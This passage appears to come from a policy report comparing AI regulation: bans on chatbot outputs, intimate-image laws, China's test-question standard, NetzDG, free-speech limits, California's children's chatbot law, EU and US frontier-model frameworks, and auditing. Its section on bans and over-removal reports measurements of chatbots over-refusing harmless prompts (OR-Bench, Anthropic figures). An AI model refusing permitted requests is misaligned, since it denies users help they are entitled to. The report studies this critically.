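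The two standards are less contradictory than the Business Council thought. If a permitted check wrongly classes a 16-year-old as an adult, the operator has used the required method and has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor, so both conditions appear to be met. An operator that made a proper check would then not be liable for an honest mistake. The law is less clear when a user who has passed the check later tells the chatbot that she is 13. The operator's computers have received her statement, but a court may have to decide whether that gives the operator actual knowledge.

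Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the age check must include reasonable safeguards against circumvention, and an operator can accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't require government ID or keeps the user anonymous. They must delete the information immediately after the check, with exceptions for legal duties. Deletion protects privacy but leaves auditors with less evidence that the checks took place.

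An adult who wants a chatbot with opinions will have to prove their age, and an operator that finds age checks too expensive can offer everyone the children's version.

### What is exempt

The law's definition of "AI companions" covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which appears to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. The law exempts customer service, "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", and a business's internal use. The first two exemptions apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics.

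That condition makes the exemption narrow. Most general chatbots can discuss almost anything, so they don't qualify even when a student uses them only for chemistry. The lack of an exemption for education worried the Business Council. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that companies might have to restrict tutoring tools and coding assistants. To apply the exemption, an inspector has to test what the system can do, so even this output ban depends partly on a system property.

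### Intimate images in Europe and America

Bans on non-consensual intimate images have a clearer target than bans on flattery, but an inspector needs facts from outside the output to apply them. An image cannot show whether the person in it consented, and a convincing fake may not show whether the person exists. The European Union and the United States deal with this problem differently.

The EU added its prohibition to the AI Act in 2026, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Earlier that year, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused a scandal by undressing women in photographs at users' request. The ban, which the Parliament and the Council agreed on in May, covers sexual or intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. It forbids firms to sell AI systems for making such material, or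 systems that lack reasonable safety measures against it. People who use a system to make such material also break the ban. Firms had until December 2, 2026, to comply.

Most of this is a ban on systems, which are defined by their output. If an app advertises that it can undress people, the advertisement may be sufficient evidence. A general image generator is harder to judge, because almost any capable one could make such an image if its safeguards failed. The phrase about reasonable safety measures addresses this by having inspectors examine the safeguards, much as California's chatbot law does. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

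The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. When the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. The Act exempts several uses, including disclosures for law enforcement and medical purposes, and excludes images that are a matter of public concern.

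Since May 2026 the Act has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must come from the person depicted or a representative, and must include a statement that the publication was not consensual. Platforms need this statement because they can't tell from the image alone whether the person consented, and they are responsible only once they receive the request. An auditor can check most of this by comparing the time of the request with the time of removal. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty and can act when a platform fails to "reasonably comply", so a single late removal is not necessarily a violation.

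A platform has only two days to decide whether a request is genuine, and it has little reason to refuse. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use false requests to suppress lawful images, including journalism. The removal duty also doesn't cover images that a user generates and keeps, or sends by private email. The EU's ban applies to the generator, so it can cover images before anyone shares them.

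### China's test questions

China combines a list of forbidden content with a numerical test. Its 2023 rules for generative AI forbid services to generate several kinds of content, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025, sets out how providers should assess themselves. The standard lists 31 risks in five categories:

- content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power
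- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- infringement of other people's rights, such as privacy
- inaccuracy or unreliability in services with special safety needs, such as medical information

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. An assessor who checks answers by hand samples at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and may refuse no more than 5% in the second.

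A model that gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would still pass, even though the underlying rules forbid such answers. The questions are meant to be difficult, like OpenAI's test conversations about self-harm, which makes this allowance more reasonable. However, the provider writes the questions, and an easy set would produce a good score.

The limit on refusals, which New York's law lacks, is the part most worth copying, because without it the easiest way to pass would be to refuse every sensitive question. The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer would otherwise tell its model to avoid.

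### How much harmless content do bans remove?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is the best-known test of whether firms overreact to a ban. From 2018 it required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days, with fines of up to €50 million. To impose a fine, the authorities had to show that a network's handling of complaints was systematically deficient, so one wrong decision was not enough. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the law.

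In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed or blocked about 21% of the items reported under the NetzDG, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. These first figures gave little support to critics' prediction that networks would delete anything someone complained about. Echikson and Knodt (2018) concluded in *Germany's NetzDG* that the law had not led platforms to remove posts before assessing them, but they were unsure that it had achieved much.

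These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The networks usually checked a post against their own rules first, and the count could omit posts they deleted for breaking those rules. Facebook reported only 1,704 items, against more than 200,000 each for YouTube and Twitter, largely because its complaint form was hard to find. The German authorities fined it €2 million in 2019 for incomplete reporting. A low removal rate also does not show whether the removed posts were unlawful.

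*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, published in 2024 by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, examined that last question. Its researchers collected comments on Facebook and YouTube, noted which ones later disappeared, and had lawyers assess a sample. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were legal. But the study can't establish that NetzDG caused the deletions. Platforms also delete spam and legal abuse under their own rules, page owners moderate their own pages, and some people delete their own comments. The proportions were also high in Sweden and France, which had no law quite like NetzDG.

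The law also seems to have done some good. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful after it took effect, and that anti-refugee crimes fell more in places with more far-right social media use. On balance, the evidence from Germany doesn't support the prediction that networks would delete posts en masse on complaint. We don't know how many lawful posts they removed as a precaution, because nobody required them to measure it.

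With chatbots, over-refusal is easier to measure, since a tester can ask harmless questions and count the refusals. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) generated 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are not and tried them on 32 language models. Models that refused more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlation does not mean that the trade-off is unavoidable, since a better model can improve on both.

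The measured rate of over-refusal also depends heavily on the questions. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that, in its own test, Claude Opus 4 refused about 0.07% of harmless requests and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, about 0.45%. That test covered ordinary requests on sensitive subjects, whereas OR-Bench uses prompts likely to cause mistaken refusals. A legal limit on over-refusal would have to specify which kind of test applies, or firms would choose the easier one.

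Over-refusal may harm children more than these averages suggest. A RAND study found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. Some of them presumably have nobody else to ask. This is another reason to pair a ban on harmful replies with a compulsory referral to a crisis service.

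### Free speech and product design

The US Constitution limits which outputs a law can ban. Courts presume that a law is invalid if it is "content-based", meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. The government can overcome this presumption only by passing strict scrutiny, which means proving that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. This test reflects a distrust of government, which might otherwise use a law against harmful speech to suppress ideas it dislikes. Minors also have free-speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the evidence of harm was weak.

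Sexual content is an exception. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test and upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. New York can cite that decision to defend its clause on sexually explicit material, but probably not its clauses on flattery and opinions, because the ruling depended on the states' established power to keep sexual material from children.

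Laws against political deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) have had trouble in court. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case brought by the maker of a parody video. He found that the law restricted speech based on its content and that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. Laws against intimate deepfakes have a better chance of surviving in court, because they protect an identifiable victim's privacy and define what they ban more narrowly.

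Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot-character service, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let claims about defective product design proceed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

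Her decision supports the main reply to the free-speech objection, which is that laws like New York's regulate the design of a product. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* described the bill as "design-based", and the bill uses the term "design features" throughout. This reply may not work for every provision. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law that restricts personalized social media feeds for minors, but blocked the part about displaying like counts, which it considered content-based.

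On that reasoning, New York's memory clause looks fairly safe from being struck down, because it concerns what the system does with data. The ban on expressing opinions is more vulnerable, since an inspector can identify a breach only by reading what the chatbot wrote. Identifying a breach of the self-harm clause also requires reading the output, but the state's interest there is much stronger and a court could read the clause narrowly. If a court strikes down one clause, the rest remain in force under the law.

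Tech:NYC has said that the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. Another trade group, NetChoice, sued in November 2026 to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). That Act regulates social media feeds, and S9051B borrows its methods for checking age. Even if NetChoice wins, the age checks for chatbots might remain, because S9051B contains its own interim requirements for when the Act's age-check rules are not in effect. But the constitutional arguments against the Act's checks could also apply to those in S9051B.

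The easier it is to prove a breach of an output ban from the words alone, the more the ban looks like a regulation of speech. Wording it as a rule about design may help in court, but only if the rule really concerns the design, and then the inspector needs access to the system. Output bans in America are legally safest where the words or images are closely tied to a serious injury and the law can define them tightly, such as instructions for suicide or intimate images of real people.

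## Requiring development steps or system properties

A rule about the system can require a firm to take certain steps, such as assessing risks, running tests, keeping records or reporting accidents. It can also require the system to have certain properties, such as being accurate, secure or easy for a person to override. Statutes often combine these two duties in one sentence, although they need different drafting and complying with them leaves different evidence.

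### Duties to do and duties to be

A law that requires a development step has to specify who must act, what they must do and by when. An inspector can then look for dated records. A firm that has done the work has complied, whatever the results, unless the law also specifies what must happen next.

A drafter who requires a property has to define it and provide a way to tell whether a system has it. The duty applies for as long as the system is in use, so a routine update can put a firm in breach even if its staff followed every procedure. The firm can argue in its defense that it tried hard only if the law allows this through a word such as "reasonable".

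Both kinds of duty can be precise or vague, as these clauses from California's chatbot law and the EU's AI Act show.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Test the safety controls with children and parents every two years (California) | Take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks found (California) |
| Property | End a child's session after one hour unless a parent has changed the setting (California) | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy (EU) |

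Even a precise clause can miss the main danger. For example, a chatbot could end every session on the hour, as required, and still encourage self-harm in the first five minutes.

### California's duties for children's chatbots

California enacted SB 1119 as chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). The law applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines by what a chatbot can do, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. Operators that keep children out only have to check users' ages and publish how they do so. For other operators, most duties begin on July 1, 2027.

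Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must carry out and document a risk assessment. It has to report the results of any evaluation of four "covered harms" that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
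- unlawful discrimination

The "reasonable child" standard in the second item could exclude some of the children most at risk, because a depressed 14-year-old may be devastated by a message that most children would shrug off. However, the first item covers physical harm, which includes self-harm, and has no such qualifier.

In the assessment, the operator must describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. The law sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark, unlike China's standard, which has a 90% threshold.

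The operator must then take measures that reasonably mitigate any risk "identified in the risk assessment". An operator that does a shallow assessment will identify fewer risks and so have less to mitigate under this clause. The required description of methods offers some protection, since an expert reader could see what the operator failed to test. But the operator only has to publish a high-level safety policy, not the assessment, and the first independent audits are not due until 2029.

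The operator also decides, at least at first, when it needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. Companies that adjust their chatbots every few weeks will have to make this judgement often, and each time they will avoid the cost of an assessment if they decide the change is not substantial.

The protective defaults are much more precise. Until a parent changes the settings, the chatbot may not send push notifications or carry information from earlier conversations into new ones. A session may last no more than an hour, and a child may spend no more than two hours a day on the operator's companion chatbots. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. A tester can check most of these defaults by using a child's account and timing the sessions.

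The time limits will probably affect few children directly, since OpenAI says its average teenage user spends under 15 minutes a day on its chatbot. Those few may include the children who most need a limit, but they can switch to another company's chatbot when the first one stops. The memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, so a chatbot in California can remember a child's peanut allergy, which New York's law may prevent.

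Legislators replaced a precise duty in the crisis clause with a vaguer one. An earlier version gave operators 12 hours to notify a linked parent if they knew, or should have known, that a child had talked about suicide or self-harm. The enacted version applies only once the operator "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat, so an operator that never makes this determination has no duty to act. The operator must then either notify the parent "as soon as practicable", if this would not endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The higher threshold spares families an alert about every passing remark, and the crisis-line option protects children whose parents are the danger.

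Legislators also shortened the clause requiring "reasonable measures" against fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour by removing its examples of such measures, which included model training and written instructions to the model. The clause will now go out of date more slowly, but inspectors have fewer specific measures to check for.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently left memory switched on for 10,000 children could owe $50 million. New York's law doesn't specify whether penalties apply per message or per faulty feature. A harmed child can sue over breaches of the duties covering the crisis protocol, the defaults, the other safeguards for child users, the notice that they are talking to an AI, and the reasonable measures. The child can't sue over the risk assessment, which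 legislators evidently saw as a matter for prosecutors.

### The general duty that California dropped

The bill also briefly contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that the Assembly amended the bill on August 17 and August 28. The order of the versions suggests that the first amendment added the duty and the second removed it. The enacted law doesn't contain the duty.

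The duty would have required a broadly defined property of the system. It could have covered a chatbot that deepens a child's despair over several weeks without sending any message that encourages self-harm. Under the enacted law, a prosecutor has to connect such a case to one of the specific duties, for instance by showing that the operator identified the risk in its own assessment and responded inadequately.

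But operators would have had to guess which risks a court would later call unreasonable, much as New Zealand's building inspectors had to guess which walls would leak. The loss is also smaller than it looks, because SB 1119 leaves other legal duties intact, and families can still sue for negligence or over a defective product.

### The EU's requirements for high-risk systems

The AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are meant for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring, exams and policing. A companion chatbot is usually in neither group, so a program that ranks job applicants is a better example here. The EU has postponed these requirements, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

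The Act puts most duties on the "provider", roughly the developer, and many of these duties are steps the provider must carry out. The provider of the ranking program must run a risk management process throughout the program's life, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, operate a quality management system, and monitor the program after sale. The provider must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the chance that the program ranks women lower than equally qualified men. It should remove such risks by design where it can, and control or explain the rest.

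The other requirements describe the data and the program itself:

- The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative.
- The program must record events automatically.
- An employer must be able to understand its output.
- A person must be able to oversee it, disregard its ranking and stop it.
- It must be accurate enough for its purpose and withstand errors and attacks.

Most of these clauses don't set the level a program must meet. The provider must test the program against measures and thresholds it set in advance, but the Act doesn't specify the thresholds. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", which the Act doesn't quantify either. One provider might accept a 2% gap between men's and women's chances of reaching the shortlist and another a 10% gap, and both could describe their choice as appropriate.

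The Act is stricter in a few places. When police use a system to identify people remotely by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That clause is precise enough for an inspector to check whether a system requires both confirmations. The general clause on human oversight is harder to apply. An inspector can confirm that a ranking program has an override button, but a recruiter with 400 applications to read may never press it. The Act tries to address this by requiring a design that keeps overseers aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much, which is sensible but hard to test.

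### How a standard supplies the detail

The vagueness is largely deliberate. The AI Act follows a method the EU has used for products since 1985, in which the law sets essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards.

European law, for example, requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale. The standard EN 71-1 turns this into a test with a cylinder 31.7 millimetres across. If a part fits entirely inside, the toy fails.

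A standard of this kind becomes a *harmonised standard* in several stages. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write it, and their committees, which include many industry experts, agree on a text. The Commission then assesses the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a firm that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means that the authorities must assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

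This is a kind of *safe harbour*, a provision that treats a firm as compliant if it follows a named code or standard. A firm may use another method, but it then has to prove that the method satisfies the law. Most firms will find it cheaper to follow the standard. Doing so also makes *conformity assessment*, the procedure by which a firm shows before sale that its product meets the legal requirements, more predictable. For most of the sensitive uses on the AI Act's list, including recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

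The method is attractive for AI because experts can revise a standard without asking a parliament to reopen the law, and small developers get instructions they can follow. But the toy test works because people agree on what it should prevent, and because the size of toddlers' throats doesn't change. No equivalent test exists for an acceptable level of discrimination in hiring. Setting that threshold means deciding how much unfairness to tolerate, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

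Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), warning that the Act would leave value-laden choices to private standards bodies in which consumer and civil society groups have little influence. The committees could avoid setting a threshold by prescribing a procedure for choosing one. That would be easier to agree on, but it would replace a system property that the law requires with a development step. The presumption of conformity would then protect a firm that followed the procedure but chose a poor threshold.

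### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and nearly all of these duties require development steps rather than system properties. All of these developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document the model and give information to firms that build on it. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model adequately against theft and attack.

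A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks and follow it. It must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it must define levels of risk in advance and say which it would accept. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how the model should behave, gives the test results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code also generally calls for testing by independent experts.

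Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

The developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable, as the provider of the ranking program does. But it has to submit that proposal in writing before release to the AI Office, which can demand more information, evaluate the model and seek changes. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How well the code works therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough people who can recognise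 a weak argument.

### Three American laws that enforce a developer's own promises

Three American states regulate the most capable models in a similar way. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees signs of a consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 came first. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

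| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

All three address catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers, among other things, foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. California's definition also includes damage of more than $1 billion.

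SB 53's central duty requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" a list of topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and using national and international standards (statutory text on Counsel Stack, 2025). A developer's lawyers will rely on the word "approaches". A California State Assembly analysis confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards and has developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a stricter version of SB 53, in which frameworks must show alignment with standards and include independent assessments.

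How strict the law is depends mostly on what the developer writes in its framework. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test every model for help with biological weapons and will not release one that gives an untrained person significant help. The company breaks the law if it skips the test or releases such a model anyway. If the framework promises only to "consider appropriate testing", it is hard to see what would count as a breach. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

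Publication limits this to some extent, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own has to do so publicly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

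*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, gives a fuller defence. Governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. But the report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

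*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's annual audits address part of this criticism, but auditors check only whether companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. An honest audit of a weak framework can produce a clean report. Illinois's maximum fines are also small for the largest AI companies. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, puts them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

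The three laws also have something like the EU's safe harbour. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that developers may satisfy some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Congress has not yet enacted a comprehensive framework, but a future one could add detail to the state laws without the states having to write it.

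### Why properties disappeared from the drafts

Earlier bills in California and New York would have required AI systems to have certain properties. SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53 that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), critics called this requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development, and SB 53 omits it. The critics had a point about open models, since a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

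New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53 has no such ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the core requirements of the two laws are largely identical after New York's amendment. SB 1119 lost its general duty in a similar way.

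Legislators likely chose to require steps rather than a level of safety partly because of industry opposition and partly because steps were easier to specify. If a law requires only steps, a developer can follow its framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model without breaking the law. A drafter could keep a narrow property requirement alongside the steps, such as a ban on release if the developer's own tests put the model above the limit in its framework. The developer would then at least have to abide by the result of its assessment as well as carry it out.

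### Evidence from factories and food

Some of the best evidence on whether required planning reduces harm comes from pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states required or encouraged factories to plan how to use and release fewer toxic chemicals. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in states with and without such programmes. She accounted for lasting differences between plants and for national trends.

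Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to other plants. They were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source. This effect is large, given that the laws generally let plants decide whether to carry out their plans. But it lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. A likely explanation is that plants found cheap savings when they made their first plans, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping an unneeded solvent, and found fewer in later plans.

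The plants reported the figures themselves, and they could stop reporting a chemical once their use of it fell below a legal threshold. Bennear later estimated that such reporting rules might explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts. The rules could also explain some of the 30%, though plants in the comparison states could drop below a threshold too.

Food safety law provides evidence about a rule's effect on illness. The American rules for meat plants follow a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), which the United States extended to juice in 2001. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett, in *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (2017), estimated from outbreak records that the juice rule reduced juice-related illnesses by between 462 and 508 a year.

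However, the juice rule requires producers not only to have a plan but also to treat the juice so that the number of the most resistant dangerous microbes falls by a factor of 100,000. The meat rules also came with limits on *Salmonella*, such as no more than 12 positive samples in a set of 51 chickens. These evaluations therefore can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of the numerical requirements, and they don't support relying on a plan alone.

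The *Salmonella* figures also suggest that the benefit can fade. About 20% of chickens carried the bacteria before the meat rules. The Department of Agriculture found the bacteria in about 9% of its samples in 2000, but in about 16% in 2005. In 2006 it announced that it would watch plants with poor results more closely, and the figure fell to about 11%. The department warned that it hadn't designed this sampling to estimate national rates, so the trend is only suggestive.

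Workplace safety allows a more direct comparison between having a plan and carrying it out. California has required employers to have a written injury prevention programme since 1991. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), by John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, found that inspectors usually checked only whether the document existed. Penalties for lacking one averaged about $150, and those citations had no clear effect on injuries. In about 5% of inspections, the inspector went further and cited the employer for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate accidents. Injuries at those firms fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Some of that fall may have been a return to normal after a bad year, but the difference between the two kinds of citation is still notable.

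The effect may fade less for AI developers than for these firms. A chemical plant runs the same process for decades, so its planners eventually run out of cheap improvements. An AI developer releases a new model every few months, with new abilities and new faults, so assessors have something new to find each time. But nobody has yet measured whether the AI laws reduce harm at all.

### When the paperwork replaces the safety

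Critics of required planning argue that it can be worse than no requirement, because extensive paperwork reassures people who would otherwise have inspected the system. In one well-documented case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, its manufacturer had completed a "safety case", a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe after some thirty years of service and had treated the work as a formality. The safety case missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft and left about 40% of the hazards it listed unresolved.

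The critics have a further argument in the case of AI. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study supported by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) found that four regulatory systems, including the AI Act, all call for firms to identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. This assumes that a firm can foresee and control what its system does, and both assumptions are less safe when an AI agent chooses its own means of reaching a goal. Knowledge is also split along the supply chain between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the operator, who knows the use but may never learn of the weaknesses.

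Under SB 1119, a start-up that builds a virtual friend on another company's model must assess the risks to children, yet it can't examine the model's training. An American meat-grinding company made a similar complaint about *Salmonella*, which can arrive in the meat it buys. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that the government couldn't treat failure to meet the *Salmonella* limit as proof of insanitary conditions at the plant. The AI Act's duty to inform firms further along the supply chain helps to close this information gap, and California could have placed a similar duty on developers.

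The reply to the critics is that somebody has to read the file and compare it with the machine. The Nimrod's unresolved hazards were in the document, and a competent reviewer could have asked about them before the aircraft flew again. Without a document, the reviewer would have had nothing to question. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he proposed making them much shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage people from starting with the conclusion.

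An AI law can apply the same lesson by requiring a short assessment that lists the unresolved risks first, names the person who accepted each one, and states what test result would have stopped the release. A false or empty answer to any of these is easier to expose than a weakness somewhere in a 300-page document, and the person who signed has a reason to check whether the answer is true.

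## Auditing development steps and system properties

A signed risk assessment is more trustworthy if someone outside the firm, usually an auditor, will check it. Auditors may work for accounting firms, testing laboratories or nonprofits. They can establish that a firm followed its procedures, or that its system behaved well in particular tests. Neither finding proves that the system is safe, although readers may take a clean report as proof that it is.

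### What an auditor does

An auditor needs criteria to judge a system against. California's rule that a child's chatbot session must end after an hour is specific enough that any two auditors would apply it in much the same way. California also requires operators to "reasonably mitigate" the risks they find, which leaves the auditor to decide how much mitigation is reasonable. An auditor who uses the operator's definition can establish that the operator follows its own standard, but not that it complies with the law.

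The auditor then needs access. With an ordinary account, an auditor can time sessions and read replies, but can't see which tests the operator ran before release or what it did about the results. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to examine a model's inner workings and the records of its development. Sometimes those records don't exist. Developers often regard documentation as optional and a waste of time, according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*

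Another company may hold the information an auditor needs. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit of a job-placement service run by Barcelona's city council. The service's staff searched for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform whose matching and ranking methods neither they nor the auditor could see. The auditor could measure who reached the shortlists, but not how much the software contributed to any differences.

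No auditor can read every file, so most audits rely on samples. A sample is evidence about the remaining files only if the auditor chooses it, since a firm could pick its good files. Even complete data can mislead an auditor who looks only at the average. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs and found no significant overall difference between men and women. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women were only 79% as likely as men to be shortlisted, just under the 80% that American practitioners treat as a warning sign of discrimination. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

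Records show what the operator did, but the auditor has to test the system to learn how it behaves. A chatbot can be dangerous even if its operator ran every required test. If the operator keeps no records, a chatbot that does well in the auditor's tests could become dangerous with the next update without anyone noticing. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, therefore combine interviews about how people built and used a system with a review of its data, models and test results. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems in both. They don't claim to have shown that better procedures cause better results.

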